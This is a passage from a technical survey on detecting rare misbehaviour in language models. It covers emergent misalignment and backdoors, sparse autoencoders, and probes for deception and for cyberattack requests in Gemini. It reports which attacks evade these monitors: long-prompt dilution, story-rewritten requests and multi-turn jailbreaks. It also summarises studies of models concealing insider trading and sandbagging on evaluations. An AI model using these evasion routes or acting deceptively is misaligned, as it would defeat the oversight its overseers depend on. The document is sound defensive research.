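Surprisingly, the general solution has a lower loss on medical questions, the one area where both solutions are supposed to give bad advice. One of the researchers suggested in the comments on the post that this may be because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and occasionally fails. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it a probability of 0.6 on the 95% of medical questions that it recognises and 0.001 on the other 5%. The narrow model's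 average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83, because the logarithm makes the loss very large on the few questions it fails to recognise.

A commenter objected that language models are very good at telling when a question is medical, so such failures should be rare. Another pointed out that changing a model's overall personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, since a condition requires learning how the right output depends on the input. The second explanation does not require the model to misjudge whether a question is medical, but the experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

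Backdoor training may have produced a condition, when training on bad medical advice did not, partly because the models with backdoors also saw a great deal of ordinary text in which the unusual response would have been wrong. A dataset of bad medical advice contains no such examples, so a general trait fits it just as well as a narrow one. The lack of such examples cannot be the whole explanation, because adding good advice in other domains also failed to produce a condition. A distinctive phrase may be easier to learn as a condition than a broad subject such as medicine, but the two sets of experiments also differed in their models, behaviours and amounts of data.

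Models trained with a weaker penalty only appeared to be narrowly misaligned. They gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became generally misaligned when Turner and colleagues scaled up the learned parameters. Training had suppressed the general trait without removing it, and testing only the outputs of the unscaled models would not have revealed this.

Later work supports the part of this account that says ordinary training favours the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. Other methods might still find a better solution.

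The broader phenomenon may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and describes the reason for the broad generalisation as contested. These problems matter more for the ratings that Turner and colleagues used to decide which models were narrow than for the efficiency and noise tests, which measured training loss.

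## What sparse autoencoders recover and miss

Unlike a researcher who planted a backdoor, an auditor usually does not know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help by listing what a model encodes, without labelled examples of any particular feature. Antoun and colleagues used them to study the Gaperon triggers. Researchers interpret each latent, or dictionary entry, by reading the inputs that activate it.

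### Why the training objective favours common features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one number per latent, and the decoder uses these numbers to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

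Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the decoder directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes each active latent in proportion to the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, which keeps most latents at zero.

Suppose a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, where it shifts the activations by a vector of length $s$, and no existing latent responds to it. Each input with the feature then adds $s^2$ to the loss. A new latent that points in the right direction and contributes a length $a$ reduces this to $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$. The best length is $s-\lambda/2$, and the average loss then falls by

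$$p\left(s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Using a spare latent for a feature with $s$ above $\lambda/2$ therefore lowers the loss, however rare the feature is. But the dictionary has a fixed size, so there may not be a latent for every feature. If all features are equally strong, the loss is lowest when the latents go to the most common ones.

The gradient contains the same factor $p$. An input that leaves a latent off does not change that latent's encoder or decoder weights. A latent for a rare feature therefore gets a useful gradient only on the few inputs that contain the feature, and it learns slowly for the same reason a classifier learns rare classes slowly.

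### A concept seen once per billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports their finding that a dictionary acquires latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) gives an example from the same work, in which some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods had latents but smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections did not. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that reliably capturing a concept that occurs once per billion tokens might take a billion latents.

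We would expect that estimate if the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. The rarest concept in a dictionary that covers the $N$ most common ones then has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents covers concepts that are ten times as rare.

Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. This test cannot distinguish a useless latent from one that detects something extremely rare. A latent that correctly detected a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would have a 99% chance of counting as dead.

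The number of training examples also limits what sparse autoencoders can recover. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trained autoencoders on 50 million tokens and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose larger dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens. The table shows how many examples of a concept that occurs once per billion tokens such training sets would contain, if occurrences are independent.

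| Training tokens | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 8 billion | 8 | 0.03% |

A language model trains on far more text than its autoencoder does. A pair of terms that co-occurred 1,000 times in the OLMo training data appeared about once per two billion tokens. An autoencoder trained on 8 billion tokens of the same text would get about four examples of the pair. The model may therefore have had enough examples to learn a fact when the autoencoder had too few to learn a latent for it.

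### When extra latents subdivide common features

A larger dictionary finds more features only if the extra latents represent new ones. Some features vary in several dimensions, such as colour, whose hues form a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. They trained autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

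They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on inputs that contain the feature. Suppose this loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for a manifold, while a simple yes-or-no feature needs only one latent to reduce its loss from 1 to 0. Take a manifold that is present in 10% of inputs and already has 1,000 latents, with $\beta = 0.05$. One more latent lowers the total loss by about

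$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05} \approx 0.0000035$$

Using a latent to represent a yes-or-no feature would lower the loss by the feature's frequency. If the feature is rarer than about one in 280,000, using the latent to add a 1,001st subdivision to the common manifold would lower the loss more.

For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that every feature is a manifold with the same $\beta$, and that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, $N$. When $\alpha$ is larger, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents find five times as many features. Even when only the most common feature was a manifold, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents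 found just 3 million features, and the other 97 million subdivided the manifold.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how quickly activation frequency falls from the most to the least active latents in Gemma Scope. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic scales, which they took to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. Both interpretations assume one latent per feature, and that assumption is in doubt.

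The estimate of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could vary in strength, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

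They also looked for direct evidence of subdivision, which should produce many latents with nearly identical directions. In one layer of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, few latents had such close neighbours. In the dictionary they examined in detail, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead. An image model had more near-duplicates, but these may have been plain copies. The evidence so far suggests that severe subdivision does not occur in language models, though this search was very limited.

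### A clean detector with exceptions

A latent can also miss particular cases of the feature it seems to detect, a problem called feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues describe it as a general feature coming to miss some cases, which specialised latents detect instead.

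The sparsity penalty favours absorption. Suppose text about birds shifts the activations by a unit vector $g$, and text about eagles adds a further, perpendicular unit vector $s$. A natural dictionary would have a bird latent with direction $g$ and an eagle latent with direction $s$. Both would be active on eagle text, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. But if the eagle latent had the direction $g+s$ instead, it could reconstruct the whole shift by itself. The vector $g+s$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty would fall to about $1.41\lambda$ with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

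The bird latent must then stay off for eagles. This is easy to arrange with encoder weights $g-s$, which give 1 for other birds and $1-1=0$ for eagles.

Suppose a latent activates on all text about birds except text about eagles. If eagles make up 1% of bird text, the latent detects 99% of bird text with no false positives. An auditor who reads only the texts that activate it will see birds every time and find nothing wrong. To find the exceptions, the auditor needs another way to identify text about birds. The same could happen to a latent for insecure code if one unusual kind of security flaw had its own latent. The dictionary would still represent that flaw, but a monitor that watched only the general latent would miss it.

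### Training on selected data

One way to recover a rare feature is to make it more common in the autoencoder's training data. Muhamed and colleagues start with a general autoencoder and a few examples from a domain, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and continue training on that text. If the retrieved text is 1% of the corpus and contains every mention of a concept, the concept becomes 100 times as frequent. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. The autoencoder trained further on this text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than one trained further on the general corpus. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that some latent promoted most strongly.

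They also replaced the average loss with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Suppose 4,095 tokens in a batch have a loss of 1 and a single token has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, that token has 0.02% of the weight. Tilted training with $t=1$ raises its weight in the gradient to 1.3%, and $t=3$ raises it to 98%. On a very small language model, tilted training reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The method cannot help with a concept that never appears in a batch, and it gives the same extra weight to any input that is hard to reconstruct, including meaningless noise.

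Muhamed and colleagues' main practical test used short biographies of professors and nurses. In the classifier's training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They switched off the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy. This figure was 24.4% before any change.

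| Dictionary | General autoencoder | Specialised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth of full size | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary helped most when the general one was too small. At full size, retraining the classifier removed almost all of the difference. Gender is a common feature, so these results are better evidence of finer control than of recovering rare features. Selecting the data also requires knowing the domain, and an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour may not know it.

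### Giving rare and common latents the same learning rate

Vafaii and colleagues changed the learning rule instead of the data. Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the decoder directions and $\Phi^*$ their best values for the current batch, with the latents' activations held fixed. Let $E$ be a matrix whose entry $E_{ij}$ is how often latents $i$ and $j$ are active together, so its diagonal gives each latent's own frequency. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then follows

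$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)\,E$$

Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution. This multiplies the right-hand side by the inverse of a matrix $E_p$, which contains the frequencies that the model expects. If $E_p$ equals $E$, the two cancel:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)$$

The natural gradient shrinks every error at the same rate. For example, suppose one latent is active on 10% of inputs, another is active on 0.01%, and they are never active together. Plain gradient descent takes about $30/\eta$ to remove 95% of the error in the common latent's direction and $30{,}000/\eta$ in the rare latent's direction, while the natural gradient takes $3/\eta$ for each.

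By the theorem, if the most common latent is $N$ times as frequent as the rarest, plain gradient descent takes at least $N$ times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. If frequencies fall as $1/i$ across a million latents, $N$ is a million. In a simplified analysis of Adam, which most standard autoencoders use, the slowest direction still takes at least 1,000 times as long in this example.

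Equal rates do not make up for missing examples, because the theorem requires every latent to have some activity in the batch. The theorem also assumes that the activations and expected frequencies are given, so it describes how quickly a decoder direction improves once its latent responds to something, but not how the latent comes to respond to the right inputs.

The full method, BeFOND, also replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments to the latents for each input, during which latents that explain the same part of the activations suppress one another. This suppression matters because features in superposition overlap, so a common feature can look like a rare one. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. When the evidence changes from a half-wet roof to a wet one, rain becomes more likely, and the correct probability of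 the sprinkler falls from 29% to 3%. BeFOND's estimate falls from 23% to 2%, while the best encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum, as most standard ones do, gives an estimate that falls only from 14% to 6%.

One test of how well sparse autoencoders recover rare features used a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features and an autoencoder with the same number of latents. Recovery of the rarest 25% was scored by F1, which combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. BeFOND scored 0.280 after 1,000 updates, higher than two variants with ordinary gradients scored after 100,000. In the finished runs, it also beat all the standard autoencoders tested. However, the variants were tuned separately, so the gap does not measure the effect of the learning rule alone.

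A score of 0.280 is still low in absolute terms. A detector would get that score if it found 28% of occurrences and 28% of its detections were correct. The benchmark's features are also not very rare. The rarest has a frequency of one in 2,000, so it would appear about 1,000 times in those 1,000 updates. A concept that occurs once per billion is 500,000 times as rare.

On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, a single BeFOND latent detected concepts with an average accuracy of 78.9% over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best competing method trained on as much data. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's accuracy after about 6 million training tokens, instead of 8 billion, but the same amount of training took 12 to 14 times as long as with a standard autoencoder. None of these tests measured accuracy on rare concepts separately.

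### Purple underparts

Another way to check a dictionary is to look for features that people have labelled and that it ought to contain. Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, for bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes. They matched each attribute to the latent, or small group of latents, whose activity agreed best with the labels.

The match failed for the rare attribute "purple underparts", as none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed a bird with this attribute. Klotz and colleagues say too few images had it for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated latent. That is plausible, but the autoencoder had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of attributes, so a shortage of latents could also explain the failure. A single example also can't establish how matching depends on frequency.

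The autoencoders also missed some common distinctions. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded mostly to birds that were orange underneath, so they captured the colour but not its position.

Klotz and colleagues tested such fine distinctions directly by using an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. They checked whether the latents matched to each attribute switched on or off as they should. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's outputs, agreement with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A latent can therefore track an attribute across ordinary photographs without responding when only that attribute changes.

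### Missing from the dictionary or from the model?

Averaged over all the attributes, linear probes trained on CLIP's outputs agreed with the labels much better than the latents did, so the outputs contained a good deal of information that the dictionaries had not isolated. Klotz and colleagues give no separate probe result for purple underparts, so the experiment cannot show that CLIP fails to encode them.

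Showing that a model represents a distinction missing from the dictionary requires evidence that does not depend on the dictionary, such as a probe that detects the distinction or correct answers from the model on examples that require it. If both tests fail, the model is more likely to lack the distinction, but a badly chosen question or too few labelled examples could also explain the failures.

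A large reconstruction error on an individual input can also be a clue that the dictionary is missing a feature. In the earlier example, a feature shifts the activations by a length of 10 and everything else has a total variance of 100. Suppose a dictionary explains 65% of that variance, the minimum that Templeton and colleagues report, and has no latent for the feature. An ordinary input then has a squared error of about 35, and an input with the feature has about 135, so the individual input stands out. But if the feature occurs once in 10,000 inputs, it raises the average error by only 0.01, which would not be noticeable in the overall score. A feature with a length of 3 would add only 9 to an input's error, which could easily be hidden by the normal variation between inputs.

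A large error does not identify the missing feature, because the error looks much the same whichever concept is missing. Muhamed and colleagues therefore argue for latents tied to particular rare concepts.

### Better for discovery than for detection?

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They base this on two large evaluations. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when one class was much rarer than the other. In the other, covering 500 concepts, simple methods such as logistic regression detected concepts better than autoencoders. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google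 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do, and usually contain less. Peng and colleagues accept that newer work reports better results on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

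The positive examples start from a question whose answer is a concept, such as what makes readers click on a headline. Answering it with a classifier requires a list of candidate concepts, which a sparse autoencoder's dictionary supplies. An auditor looking for an undescribed behaviour also needs such a list, which is a good reason to use an autoencoder in an audit.

However, an "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher cannot name in advance, and it may be very common in the data. The headline study also had a measured outcome to compare with the latents, but an auditor who has never seen the bad behaviour does not. The dictionary is also likely to lack a latent for any behaviour rare enough to escape testing.

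Even if a sparse autoencoder had a latent for a rare distinction, interpreting it would be difficult. The usual method is to give a language model texts that strongly activate the latent and ask what they have in common. If the latent is active once per billion tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing such a text.

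## Training and running probes when positive examples are few

An auditor who has a few examples of a rare behaviour can train a probe to recognise more of them, without needing a sparse autoencoder that has a suitable latent. But the probe has few positive examples (texts that show the behaviour) to learn from, and almost all the texts it classifies in use are negative.

### Fitting a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts and record the activations at one layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. Each token has its own activation vector, so they also need a rule for combining the vectors, such as averaging them or keeping only the last. Let $h_i$ be the combined vector for text $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. A linear probe gives text $i$ the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)})$ of being positive, and training looks for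 the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i c_i\left[-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small. The factor $c_i$ can make examples of the rarer class count for more. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, the two classes have equal influence if each positive counts 175 times as much as each negative.

A probe trained this way can use any pattern that correlates with the labels. If spam emails tend to be long, a probe can do well by reading length from the activations, even if the model ignores length when it judges an email. A probe's success therefore shows that the distinction, or something correlated with it, can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

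### Is the probe doing the learning?

A flexible probe may also learn the task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

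| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

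Reducing the number of training examples made the part-of-speech probes more selective, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. But a probe can still overfit when data is scarce. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless the points are specially arranged. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe could separate 10 randomly chosen emails from 1,750 others without error. A probe therefore has to be tested on new emails to show whether it has learned a general rule.

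Researchers have disputed how to build the control task, which gives each word a random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the activations may already encode what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word.

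A control can instead test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had used more than position. In the spam example, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among emails of similar length.

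### A handful of positives

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested how many positive examples a probe needs when negatives are plentiful. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. It compared probes trained on all the negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

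The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probe designs. The last column gives the change in the share of positives caught when the probe wrongly flags 1% of negatives. The bottom two rows are for spam probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in share caught (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
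| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | 0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

A simple calculation suggests why negatives help most when positives are few. Suppose a probe's direction is the difference between the average positive and the average negative activations. If individual activations vary with variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, the estimated difference has a variance of

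$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is $0.4\sigma^2$. Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to $0.2\sigma^2$, the same as having ten of each. Further negatives hardly help, because the remaining error comes from the five positives. With 100 of each, the variance is only $0.02\sigma^2$ to begin with, so there is little left to gain.

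The negatives help the probe separate spam from ordinary emails, but they provide no information about ordinary text messages. This may be why the gain mostly disappeared in the bottom rows.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had the language model GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC of the five best designs by 0.026 and the share of spam caught by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the number worked best. Using 10 or 20 times as many usually made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples to start from. Some generated emails were nearly identical, and a probe may learn the generator's style instead of the behaviour. Generated examples are also unlikely to include forms of the behaviour that look nothing like the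 real examples.

Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on the larger models usually did better with 1 to 10 examples. There were exceptions. In the text-message test, for example, the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed the one on the 4-billion-parameter model.

These results are more about scarce labels than rare distinctions. Spam and lying are common subjects in text, so the models' training data probably included many examples of both. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only cases where the model could answer correctly. A probe may need far more examples to detect a behaviour that was rare in the model's training data and that the model encodes weakly.

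### Two positives in 2,560 responses

Tyagi and Heimersheim could train on a handful of positives and still test on a balanced set because they had plenty of spam left over. When a behaviour is really rare, there are too few examples for testing as well. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained probes to predict whether a model would respond to a harmful request by proposing a harmful action, such as filtering out job applicants from poor areas. Qwen3.5-9B proposed a harmful action in only 2 of the 2,560 responses used to choose the best layer.

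The probe's accuracy on these responses was 93.83%, lower than the 99.92% it would have scored by always predicting "safe". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe responses, was 96.91%. These figures imply that it caught the only two unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 158 safe ones.

Catching two out of two is weak evidence. A probe that catches only a quarter of unsafe responses would catch both of two independent cases one time in 16, and these two were not independent, because they came from the same family of related requests. To estimate the uncertainty, Bonás and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 11 families, with replacement, from the 11 that these responses covered. The only family with unsafe responses was missing from 3,491 samples, which left balanced accuracy undefined. That is close to the expected share, $(10/11)^{11}$, or 35%. They warn that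 even a narrow confidence interval from the remaining samples would be little evidence of whether they had chosen the right layer.

### When most alarms are false

Probes have performed well in tests with more positive examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

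How useful an alarm is also depends on the base rate, which is how often deception occurs among the responses the probe will check. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the share of alarms that are real as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, TPR is the share of positives that the detector catches and FPR is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The table applies this to a million responses, with 97% of deceptive responses caught and 1% of honest ones flagged.

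| Base rate | Deceptive responses caught | Honest responses flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 485,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,700 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The probe is equally good in every row. When one response in 10,000 is deceptive, about 1% of the probe's alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 30,000 honest responses without a false alarm.

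A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more deception. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how much more is missed. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives when its threshold was set to keep false alarms below 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%.

The false-alarm rate can also change with the subject. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured their 1% rate on chat unrelated to deception, and fiction about liars might cause more false alarms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier deception probes flagged honest responses even in straightforward cases. The choice of instructions used to build the probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend separate probes for particular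 kinds of deception, so an auditor would need to know which kind to expect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call their probes promising but insufficient as a robust defence. A probe whose alarms are right 1% of the time can still help decide which responses to examine next. In the third row of the table, the probe narrows a million responses to about 10,000, which include nearly all the deceptive ones. Suppose a second check then catches 90% of the deceptive responses in this group and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would raise about 87 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% of its alarms would be real. This assumes that the probe and the second check make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if the same kinds of honest response trigger false alarms in both.

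### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's prompt. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a very long prompt. Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 5 and all others −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A 200-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens has an average of 0.5, which raises the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens leave the average at almost exactly −1, so the probe raises no alarm.

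Using only the highest token score solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless 200-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses learned weights to average the scores in each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, while a short harmful passage still produces a high score.

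The table compares this probe with three others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests. Jailbreaks are prompts altered with known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. In the rewritten attacks, a language model hid the request in a story. None of the four probes was trained on long prompts.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
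|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe handled long prompts well but missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 9% of ordinary short ones. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Its training data contained only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. Having so few examples may explain part of this gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used no training examples, also did worse on these attacks.

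The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets, some of which the table leaves out. Kramár and colleagues also used such an average to choose each probe's threshold. They state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, so when attacks are rare, one missed attack counts for much more than one false alarm, even though the weight for missed attacks is smaller than the weight for false alarms on ordinary traffic. In a million prompts with 100 attacks, one extra percentage point of false alarms means about 10,000 more of them, and missing another ten per cent of attacks means 10 more misses. The weights treat these two changes as equally bad, which makes one missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

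The published overall errors match the published rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. The five classifiers in the table rank in the same order with either weight.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. The probe classified the cases where its score was very high or very low, and the remaining 8% or so went to Gemini. The combination can beat both only because the probe and Gemini make different mistakes. A setting that sent fewer cases to Gemini still beat Gemini alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

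### What had the probe detected?

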